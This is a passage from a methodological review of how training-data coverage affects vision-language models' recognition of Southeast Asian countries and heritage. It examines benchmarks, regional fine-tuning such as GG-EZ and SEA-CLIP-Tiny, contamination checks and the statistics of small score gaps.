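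There is also no comparable figure for another region. Most web images show nothing tied to a particular culture, so the share of "culturally French" images might also be under 1%. A model also learns less from a picture if the caption doesn't name what it shows. CC3M's captions contain no proper nouns, as Udandarao and colleagues note, so a model trained only on CC3M could be trained on many pictures of Angkor Wat without learning its name.

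Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, used place names in captions instead. They collected captions mentioning any of 20 everyday things, such as a house, a road or a wedding dress, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify the country. Across three English-caption datasets, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions that named a place. In one of the datasets, Re-LAION, all of Asia accounted for 16.7%, and a country's share correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.84) but only weakly with its population (0.26). They also compared the shares with real-world figures, such as the number of households or the length of the road network, and Cambodia was among the countries whose caption shares often fell well short of those figures.

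This method has limitations. Over half the captions name no place, and Basu and colleagues left out food and festivals because these differ between cultures. The results also depend heavily on the language of the captions. South America's share was 1.6% in Re-LAION's English captions and 26.4% in its Spanish ones. Thai or Vietnamese captions might similarly raise Southeast Asia's share, but the study covers none of the region's languages. Having more pictures also doesn't guarantee more variety. Norway had 715 pictures of roads and Mexico had 274, but Mexico's were more varied. Likewise, a thousand similar photographs of Angkor Wat would show little of Cambodia.

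Outsiders can't do any of these counts for closed models, because the developers don't publish their training data. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies were strongly correlated across public datasets, so a closed dataset crawled from the same web may well have a similar pattern. But a company can also license photo archives or collect material in particular languages, and outsiders can't see how much that changes the frequencies.

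### Naming the country in a photograph

Several studies attribute differences between countries to training data without counting any of that data. *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models* (Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, could name the country where a photograph was taken. It used 21,100 photographs from the Country211 test set, 100 from each of 211 countries and territories. The photographs come with GPS coordinates, and many are ordinary snapshots with no obvious clue to the country. Two versions of the test were multiple-choice, one with four random countries as the wrong options and the other with similar countries, mostly neighbours.

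| Country | Open question (%) | Similar options (%) | Random options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 64.2 | 84.5 | 89.1 |
| Cambodia | 62.8 | 81.0 | 92.2 |
| Myanmar | 61.5 | 76.6 | 92.6 |
| Vietnam | 55.5 | 78.7 | 89.8 |
| Singapore | 51.3 | 74.9 | 80.2 |
| Indonesia | 48.8 | 67.8 | 85.0 |
| Philippines | 43.7 | 74.8 | 85.9 |
| Malaysia | 28.3 | 73.3 | 83.7 |
| Laos | 26.5 | 38.5 | 80.3 |
| Brunei | 8.7 | 21.7 | 48.8 |
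| Timor-Leste | 7.8 | 41.8 | 69.7 |
| All 211 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 75.1 |

Southeast Asia averaged 41.7% on the open question, compared with 30.9% for Western Europe and 27.7% for the average of all 16 regions. The differences between countries within Southeast Asia are much larger. With 100 photographs per country, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Thailand, Cambodia and Myanmar are effectively level, but Laos is clearly behind them.

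Models correctly picked Laos 80.3% of the time when the other options were random countries, but only 38.5% when they were similar ones. This suggests that models could often tell roughly where a picture came from, but less often which country. Brunei's 21.7% is about chance if those questions also had five options.

On the open question, all the models named the United States, India and Brazil too often. Kadiyala and colleagues suggest that these countries are over-represented in the training data or have more distinctive features. In their conclusion, they give only the first explanation, although they measured no training data. It is circular to infer a country's share of the data from how often models name it and then use that share to explain the naming. *BLEnD-Vis* also links its regional scores to representation in public training data without measuring that representation.

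The list of favoured countries also varies between tests. Kim and colleagues found that models favoured India, China and the United States on pictures of food. The two studies tested different models, but the subject of the pictures may also matter, since a model's training data could include many pictures of Chinese food and fewer of Chinese streets.

Cambodia doesn't fit the simplest version of this explanation. Basu and colleagues found it under-represented, and its economy is much smaller than Singapore's or Malaysia's, yet models scored higher on Cambodia than on either. One likely reason is that Khmer temples and script are distinctive, whereas a glass tower with an English sign could be in many cities. Kadiyala and colleagues found that buildings and visible text were among the most useful clues. Cambodia may also be well covered in the pictures that help models recognise it, such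 as those of temples, because Basu and colleagues looked at houses and roads instead. In either case, a country's overall share of images is a poor guide to how well models will recognise it.

A very low score can also come from a scoring error. Namibia scored exactly 0% on the open question but 83.4% when the alternatives were similar countries. The answer labels were ISO country codes, and Namibia's two-letter code is NA, which common data software reads as "missing". That would explain the zero without any bias in the models.

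### Mindanao: how many cases are there really?

Tanawpamana, the benchmark of Philippine heritage sites, allows a closer comparison because all its sites come from one country and one registry. Mindanao, the southern part of the Philippines, is poorly documented online. De Leon and colleagues wanted 15 sites in each category from each area, but Mindanao fell short in all ten categories despite an exhaustive search. If scarce data lowers scores, models should do worse on Mindanao's sites. But on the hard recognition questions, they averaged 69.1% for both Mindanao and the rest of the country.

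How much this tells us depends on the number of independent cases. Seven models each answered two hard questions about every site, so Mindanao's 52 sites produced 728 answers. Those answers are not independent, since one badly lit photograph can mislead all seven models. De Leon and colleagues therefore gave each site a single score, the share of its 14 answers that were right. These site scores had a standard deviation of 27.7 points, so the standard error of the difference between Mindanao's 52 sites and the other 429 is about

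27.7 × √(1/52 + 1/429) ≈ 4.1 points

and the margin of error is about 8 points. Treating every answer as a separate case would have given a margin of less than 4. In effect, 14 answers about one site carry about as much information as three independent ones.

To calculate their interval, De Leon and colleagues randomly resampled the sites 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from −7.7 to +7.5 points. A Mindanao disadvantage much larger than 8 points is therefore unlikely, but one of 5 points would fit the data. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 11 points or more. Detecting a 5-point gap as reliably would take about 550 Mindanao sites, more than the whole benchmark contains.

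The test also includes only sites that have a public photograph, and adding more such sites would not fix this. Suppose models recognise 70% of well-documented sites and 40% of poorly documented ones in every area. If 90% of the sites in one area are well documented and only 40% in another, the true averages are 67% and 52%. A benchmark limited to well-documented sites would report 70% for both. The same selection may have affected the Mindanao result, because the sites included there are probably the best documented. To test the others, someone would have to go and photograph them.

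### Matching the mix before comparing

Official status should also go with better coverage, since national treasures attract visitors and articles. Yet designated sites, many of them churches, scored 12.3 points lower than the rest, and still 5.7 points lower after De Leon and colleagues matched the mix of categories. The matching uses an adjusted score for each group:

adjusted score = sum over categories of (category weight × group's score in that category)

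Both groups get the same category weights, so neither can score higher just by having more of the easy categories. With these weights, the score for the designated sites rose to 66.7% and the score for the others fell to 72.4%.

The remaining gap could be due to chance, since a rough calculation from the spread between sites gives a margin of about 6 points. The undesignated group includes only about ten churches, and reweighting makes them count for a much larger share of the group. One researcher assigned all the categories, and matching on them can't remove differences within a category. For example, designated churches might look more alike than other churches do.

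Mindanao needs the same adjustment because only 6 of its 58 sites are designated, compared with 200 of the 441 elsewhere. Designated sites score lower, so if location made no difference, Mindanao should have scored about 4 points higher than the other areas, or about 2 points higher using the category-matched gap. It scored level with them, which may indicate a small disadvantage, but one well within the margin of error.

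Comparisons between countries need this treatment even more. Suppose a model gets 50% on dishes and 80% on landmarks for both Laos and Thailand. If dishes make up 80% of the Lao questions and 20% of the Thai ones, it will score 56% on Laos and 74% on Thailand. Researchers can remove this 18-point gap by using the same weights for dishes and landmarks in both countries. They should not match sites by how many photographs exist online, though, because that would remove the difference that the data-coverage explanation is about.

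### When the test pictures are in the training data

Most of Tanawpamana's images come from Wikimedia Commons, and Country211's come from a public photo collection that has supplied training data for CLIP models. A model may therefore have been trained on the exact test pictures and their captions. Memorising one photograph of a church would not help a model recognise the church when a visitor photographs it from another side. De Leon and colleagues cropped out captions and removed hidden metadata, which prevents models from reading the answer but does not rule out memorisation of the picture.

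This contamination can distort comparisons in either direction. If the training data includes more of the test pictures of well-known places, their lead will look too large. If every site's test picture comes from Commons, as nearly all of Tanawpamana's did, models may have seen the pictures of obscure and famous sites alike, which could hide a real gap.

When the training data is public, researchers can search it for near-copies of each test image and report scores with and without the test images that have them. For closed models, they can take new photographs of the same places and keep them offline until the test. Some of the new photographs should match the angle and light of the old ones. Otherwise, a drop in score might only mean that the new photographs were harder.

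### Why Timor-Leste's low scores are not proof

Timor-Leste, a small and little-documented country, had the lowest scores in Rice-VL and on Country211's open question. Scarce training data would produce this result, but so would other causes. The country shares an island with part of Indonesia, so even people who live there may be unable to tell which country some photographs show. When a model's confidence is low, it may also answer "Indonesia" because that is usually more likely to be correct. In Rice-VL, the judge model may have marked down good answers because it had too little information about Timor-Leste.

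Comparing things within Timor-Leste would be more informative than comparing Timor-Leste with Thailand. Researchers could choose Timorese foods, buildings and ceremonies that differ in how often they appear in an open model's training data, and have the same people take all the photographs. Timorese participants would answer the same questions as the model, to show how hard each picture is. If the model did worse on the rarer things even when people found them equally easy, scarce training data would be a much more convincing explanation.

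Counting text and pictures separately would make the test more precise. If scarce data explains the gaps, a model should find a dish that appears in many articles but few photographs easy to describe by name and hard to recognise. A dish that is common only in unlabelled photographs should not show that pattern. Something other than scarcity could still make rare things difficult, and to rule that out, researchers would need to add the missing data to a model's training and leave everything else unchanged.

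## Training on regional data and checking that the gain is real

Several teams have trained models on extra data from Southeast Asia. If a model then improves more on Southeast Asian content than on other content, missing data was probably part of the reason for its low scores. That conclusion holds only if the added data did not contain the test pictures and the extra training did not help in some unrelated way, such as teaching the model the expected answer format. Most of these teams are trying to build a better model rather than explain why the old one failed, so their experiments rarely rule out both of these other explanations.

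### How GG-EZ works

In April 2026, Cahyawijaya and colleagues published GG-EZ ("Geographical-generalization-made-easy"), a method for adapting an existing model to one region while trying to keep its abilities elsewhere. They applied it to Gemma 3 27B, an open Google VLM with 27 billion parameters, and call the result SEA-Gemma-3.

The team began with SEA-VL and a worldwide cultural dataset called CulturalGround, and kept the Southeast Asian examples. They then scored the quality of each example with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate it, and kept those that scored at least 3. It isn't clear that this second filter helped. The team had tested four reward models on 500 pairs of images that people had already rated, and the one they chose gave the better-rated image a higher score in only 44.2% of pairs. Random guessing would average 50%, although tied scores may explain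 some of the shortfall.

The team also translated general English instruction data (tasks about images, with model answers) into ten languages. Gemma 3 translated five, and Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the others, including Thai, Burmese, Lao and Khmer. Human raters had given Gemini's Burmese 4.6 out of 5 for naturalness and Gemma's 3.6. The published ratings do not cover Lao or Khmer.

In the first stage of training, the model continued its pre-training on SEA-VL and two general collections of captioned images, XM3600 and Flickr30k, with the captions translated into regional languages. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, it learned to reproduce the reference answers in the filtered and translated data.

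Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can damage what a model could do before. To limit this, the team averaged the weights of the old and new models (the numbers that training adjusts):

merged weight = β × regional weight + (1 − β) × original weight

If a weight is 0.20 in the original model and 0.30 in the regional one, β = 0.10 gives a weight of 0.21. The team tried β values of 0.05, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.70.

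### One score for two goals

To choose between the merges, Cahyawijaya and colleagues combined regional and worldwide performance in a global-regional parity score:

parity = (1 − α) × regional average + α × global average

A higher α gives more weight to worldwide performance. Its value of 0.43 is based on a 2023 index of how much contact people in the region have with people in other countries. At that value, a regional gain of 10 points offsets a global loss of about 13. The choice is debatable, since someone in Laos with few foreign contacts may still often need help with a chart or a foreign film poster.

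For the original model, the score is 0.57 × 56.3 + 0.43 × 63.5 = 59.4. For the merge with 10% of the regional weights, it is 0.57 × 63.8 + 0.43 × 64.4 = 64.1.

| Model | SEA-VQA | WorldCuisines, regional | CVQA, regional | Regional average | WorldCuisines, global | CVQA, global | Global average | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, original | 41.0 | 60.1 | 67.8 | 56.3 | 59.8 | 67.2 | 63.5 | 59.4 |
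| 5% merge | 61.2 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 63.7 | 60.0 | 68.7 | 64.3 | 64.0 |
| 10% merge | 61.7 | 60.2 | 69.5 | 63.8 | 60.0 | 68.8 | 64.4 | 64.1 |
| 50% merge | 59.5 | 51.4 | 62.6 | 57.8 | 51.6 | 61.8 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| 70% merge | 54.0 | 52.6 | 61.3 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 56.1 |
| Regional model, unmerged | 41.9 | 48.6 | 36.2 | 42.2 | 48.5 | 35.6 | 42.1 | 42.2 |

The 10% merge beats the original on both averages, so it would rank higher for any value of α. The 50% merge is better regionally but much worse globally, so it would beat the original only if α were below about 0.18.

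### Taking the gain apart

The regional average rose by 7.5 points, and 6.9 of those points came from SEA-VQA. Its score rose by 20.7 points, while the regional parts of WorldCuisines and CVQA gained 0.1 and 1.7. SEA-VQA is a small benchmark, but it counts for a third of the average.

WorldCuisines and CVQA are more useful for finding the cause, because each has a regional and a global score. If better coverage of Southeast Asia had raised the scores, the regional ones should have risen more. On CVQA, the regional score rose by 1.7 points and the global score by 1.6. On WorldCuisines, the regional score rose by 0.1 and the global score by 0.2. Apart from SEA-VQA, then, there is no sign that the new data helped specifically with the region. The original model had also scored about as well on the regional parts of these two benchmarks as on the full sets, so there may have been little gap to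 close.

The country scores suggest that part of the SEA-VQA gain may come from something other than knowledge. The original Gemma 3 scored 0.0% on the questions about Laos and 18.9% on those about Vietnam, although guessing would score 25%. The 10% merge scored 68.1% on Laos and 57.5% on Vietnam. If the eight countries count equally in the SEA-VQA score, these two account for about 13 of the 20.7 points gained.

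A model that knew nothing would still guess some four-option questions right, so a score of zero more likely means that the scoring program could not read the model's answers. The same thing seems to have happened to Gemini Pro Vision on this benchmark. Fine-tuning could have fixed the format without teaching the model anything about Laos. The 5% merge also fits this explanation, because it got nearly the whole gain from a twentieth of the change in weights. That seems a small change for learning facts about dozens of heritage items, but it could be enough to affect how a model writes its answers. The merge's score for the Philippines fell, which would be unexpected if its coverage had improved generally.

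The format of the training data also seems to matter. The model scored 41.9% when CulturalGround's open-ended questions were added, but only 21.6%, which is below chance, when its multiple-choice questions were added. Adding the regional part of WorldCuisines cut performance by 42%. The team suspects that so much food data narrowed the model's knowledge, but it could also have changed how the model answered.

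SigLIP 2, the embedding model that the team adapted, comes closer to the expected pattern. With 75% of the regional weights, its CVQA accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points on regional questions and 1.2 on the others. But it started near chance, at about 24% and 26%, and ended below 28% on both. The correctness score of the third system, an image generator, rose from 1.49 to 1.57 out of 3. The paper's headline gains of "5-15%" appear to be relative changes in scores like these, not percentage points.

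### Were the test pictures in the training data?

GG-EZ is tested on SEA-VQA and CVQA's Southeast Asian portion, but some of its training images came from SEA-VL, which selected web images for their similarity to the pictures in those two benchmarks. SEA-VQA's pictures come from UNESCO's heritage collection, so the web datasets that SEA-VL searched may well contain copies, and a similarity filter would tend to keep them.

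Cahyawijaya and colleagues state that they evaluated the models on held-out test sets, but they do not report checking whether any test images were also in the training data. A held-out question can still use an image the model saw in training. The main text of their earlier SEA-VL paper describes removing duplicates within the collection but does not mention removing benchmark images.

It is therefore unclear whether there was any overlap. If there was, a picture's caption could have taught the model to name a dance, which would help it answer many questions about the dance, but not one about the diameter of a gong.

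Some results suggest that overlap was not the main cause of the gain. The CVQA pictures also guided the filter, yet the regional CVQA score rose barely more than the global one. The unmerged model should have memorised the most, but it scored only 41.9% on SEA-VQA, about 20 points below a merged model that kept a tenth of its changes. This second result is weaker evidence if the unmerged model had memorised the answers but gave them in an unusable form.

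The filter could raise scores on SEA-VQA even if the training data and the benchmark share no images. It selected images resembling temples, dances and crafts on UNESCO's lists, so the model would have trained more on those subjects than on bus stations or school uniforms. The gain would be real, but it would be little evidence that the model had improved on the rest of Southeast Asian life.

### When native speakers disagree with the benchmarks

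The unmerged model scored worst of the six versions on the automatic tests. But when native speakers compared it with the original and the 10% merge on regional prompts, they ranked it above the original and about level with the merge. In the table, higher is better.

| Prompts | Gemma 3, original | 10% merge | Regional model, unmerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 1.69 | 1.88 | 2.75 |
| Indonesian | 2.15 | 2.07 | 2.29 |
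| Malay | 2.07 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| Thai | 2.17 | 2.29 | 2.33 |
| Vietnamese | 2.37 | 2.61 | 1.76 |
| Regional average | 2.09 | 2.22 | 2.23 |
| Global | 2.54 | 2.42 | 1.18 |

The merged and unmerged models tied on the regional average, but their scores differed widely by language. The unmerged model was far ahead in Filipino and far behind in Vietnamese. Without Filipino, it would average about 2.1, below both the merged model (2.3) and the original model it came from (2.2). Its regional gain over the original therefore depends on its Filipino score.

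Even so, the Filipino, Thai and Indonesian rankings are hard to reconcile with the model's loss of nearly half its score on regional CVQA questions. Perhaps it could write good answers in local languages but had stopped following multiple-choice instructions. The annotators may also have rewarded fluent writing without noticing wrong facts. These explanations have very different consequences for users, but a single ranking is not enough to tell them apart.

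The global results also conflict, though less. The 10% merge gained 0.9 points on the automatic tests, but people ranked it slightly below the original on global prompts. The paper's claim that the method keeps over 98% of global performance therefore depends on which measure a reader prefers.

The human tests may also overlap with the training data. One set has about 1,100 new questions, written and reviewed by native speakers, about contributors' photographs from SEA-VL. If the training data included those photographs, both adapted models had an advantage over the original model.

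### SEA-CLIP-Tiny: more data, language by language

*SEA-CLIP-Tiny*, from September 2026, gives better evidence that bears on the value of added data, though mostly for language. Habibi and colleagues trained this small embedding model to match images with captions and, through knowledge distillation, to reproduce the vectors and similarity scores of a larger "teacher" model. The training data combined CC12M, a general collection of about 11 million usable image-text pairs, with about 1.75 million pairs chosen to improve coverage of the region and its languages.

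The main test was retrieval, which means finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. The table gives the share of searches with the correct match among the first ten results. The comparison model has the same design but was trained on CC12M alone. MobileCLIP2 is a larger model trained on a much bigger general dataset.

| Language | Added training pairs | CC12M alone (%) | SEA-CLIP-Tiny (%) | MobileCLIP2 (%) |
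|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 457,603 | 2.4 | 52.4 | 9.3 |
| Indonesian | 426,051 | 9.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
| Malay | 275,043 | 7.5 | 63.2 | 50.8 |
| Thai | 171,076 | 1.0 | 33.9 | 2.7 |
| Burmese | 64,400 | 1.9 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| Javanese | 51,673 | 12.6 | 35.9 | 39.8 |
| Sundanese | 21,238 | 15.2 | 29.2 | 39.5 |

The gains follow the amount of data fairly closely, as the scarce-data explanation predicts. The three languages with over 250,000 added pairs gained 50 to 56 points over the comparison model, Thai gained 33, and the three with under 65,000 gained 14 to 23. Burmese gained less than Javanese despite having slightly more data, perhaps because the student's tokenizer truncated nearly all the Burmese captions.

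This comparison is harder to interpret because SEA-CLIP-Tiny learned from a multilingual teacher model and the comparison model did not. The teacher was also much better at Vietnamese than at Burmese. When Habibi and colleagues kept all the training data but no longer trained the model to imitate the teacher, the share of searches with the correct match in first place fell from 13.9% to 7.3%.

They also varied the data while keeping the same multilingual teacher. Training on CC12M alone gave 6.5% on that stricter measure. Adding 1.21 million pairs of mostly regional or regional-language material raised this to 9.1%, and a further 540,000 pairs of translated instruction data, from the collection made for GG-EZ, raised it to 13.9%. General material in more languages therefore improved the result more than regional pictures did.

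The exact sizes of these steps are uncertain. One version, trained on only 21,000 pairs, classified ordinary objects no better than chance but still scored 5.2% on retrieval, where random guessing among at least 1,000 candidates would score 0.1% or less. Some of the lower scores may therefore be too high, which would mean the added data helped more than reported.

The added data helped much less on cultural questions. SEA-CLIP-Tiny scored 28.2% on regional CVQA questions, compared with 25.9% for the model trained on CC12M alone and 33.5% for MobileCLIP2. Two of the three retrieval tests use everyday photographs with machine-translated captions, so a model can do well on them by learning common words, such as the Thai for "dog", without learning about Thai culture.

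Native speakers' judgments again showed smaller differences than the automatic scores. Three people per language compared the captions that SEA-CLIP-Tiny and MobileCLIP2 had ranked first for 100 images. In Javanese, they preferred SEA-CLIP-Tiny for 36% and MobileCLIP2 for 32.7%, although MobileCLIP2 has the better retrieval score. In Thai, they preferred SEA-CLIP-Tiny for 28% and MobileCLIP2 for 3.7%, and called the rest ties. A tie could mean that both captions were wrong. This must have been common in Thai, since SEA-CLIP-Tiny ranked the correct caption first for only about 9% of images on the automatic tests.

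### SEA-LION's vision models

AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of open models for the region. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes version 4 as a multimodal model trained for Southeast Asian languages and cultural contexts. But some SEA-LION models that can read images had little or no regional training on images.

One that did is Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B-VL, from October 2025. According to AI Singapore's *Model Card for Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B-VL* (2025), the model was trained on about 540,000 image-text samples and then merged with Gemma 3, much as in GG-EZ. The card reports that the model excelled at Southeast Asian tasks among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters, and refers readers elsewhere for the scores. The tests include CVQA, WorldCuisines and captioning on XM3600. GG-EZ used XM3600 for training, so anyone comparing the two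 models on that test would first have to account for the overlap.

For the 8-billion-parameter *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL* (December 2025), AI Singapore instead reports fine-tuning mainly on text, with about 9 million question-and-answer and instruction pairs. It concludes that the model kept the image abilities of the Qwen model it was built on, but doesn't claim a regional gain. The smaller *Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-4B-VL* (2026) was fine-tuned on 6.7 million text pairs and inherited its image abilities from Gemma 3.

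AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* lists only text evaluations for a 27-billion-parameter model from May 2026. The model learned from the outputs of a much larger Qwen model, and its vision comes from Qwen3.6-27B. Text training of this kind is unlikely to help with visual recognition, and text scores can't show whether the model's answers about regional pictures improved.

### Checks for a claimed gain

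These studies would benefit most from a control model, a second copy of Gemma 3 trained on the same amount of non-regional data, with the same languages and question formats, and merged in the same way. If the control also rose by 20 points on SEA-VQA, regional content would not be the reason. Both copies should use a value of β chosen on questions outside the test set, so that tuning on the test does not inflate either score.

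A person could also hand-mark Gemma 3's original answers to the SEA-VQA questions about Laos. If most were correct but badly formatted, much of the apparent gain would disappear.

Checking for copied test pictures would take little extra work, because SEA-VL's filter already compares each candidate image with every SEA-VQA picture. Likely copies could be found by looking at each candidate's highest similarity to any single picture instead of its average similarity, and the team could retrain without them. New photographs from Myanmar, Brunei and Timor-Leste would be a good further test, because the filter had no reference images from those countries.

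Small gains need question-by-question results. If b answers change from wrong to right and c change from right to wrong among n questions, the margin of error for the gain is roughly

1.96 × √(b + c)/n

On 1,800 questions, a gain of 1.7 points is a net improvement of about 31 answers. If 100 answers improved and 69 got worse, the margin of error would be 1.4 points, and the gain would probably be real. With 300 improved and 269 worse, the margin would rise to 2.6 points, and the same gain could easily be due to chance.

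Native speakers should judge the same answers that the automatic tests score, and rate correctness and fluency separately. The photographs should be new to every model. For SEA-Gemma-3, this would show whether the unmerged model's Filipino answers were more accurate or just better written.
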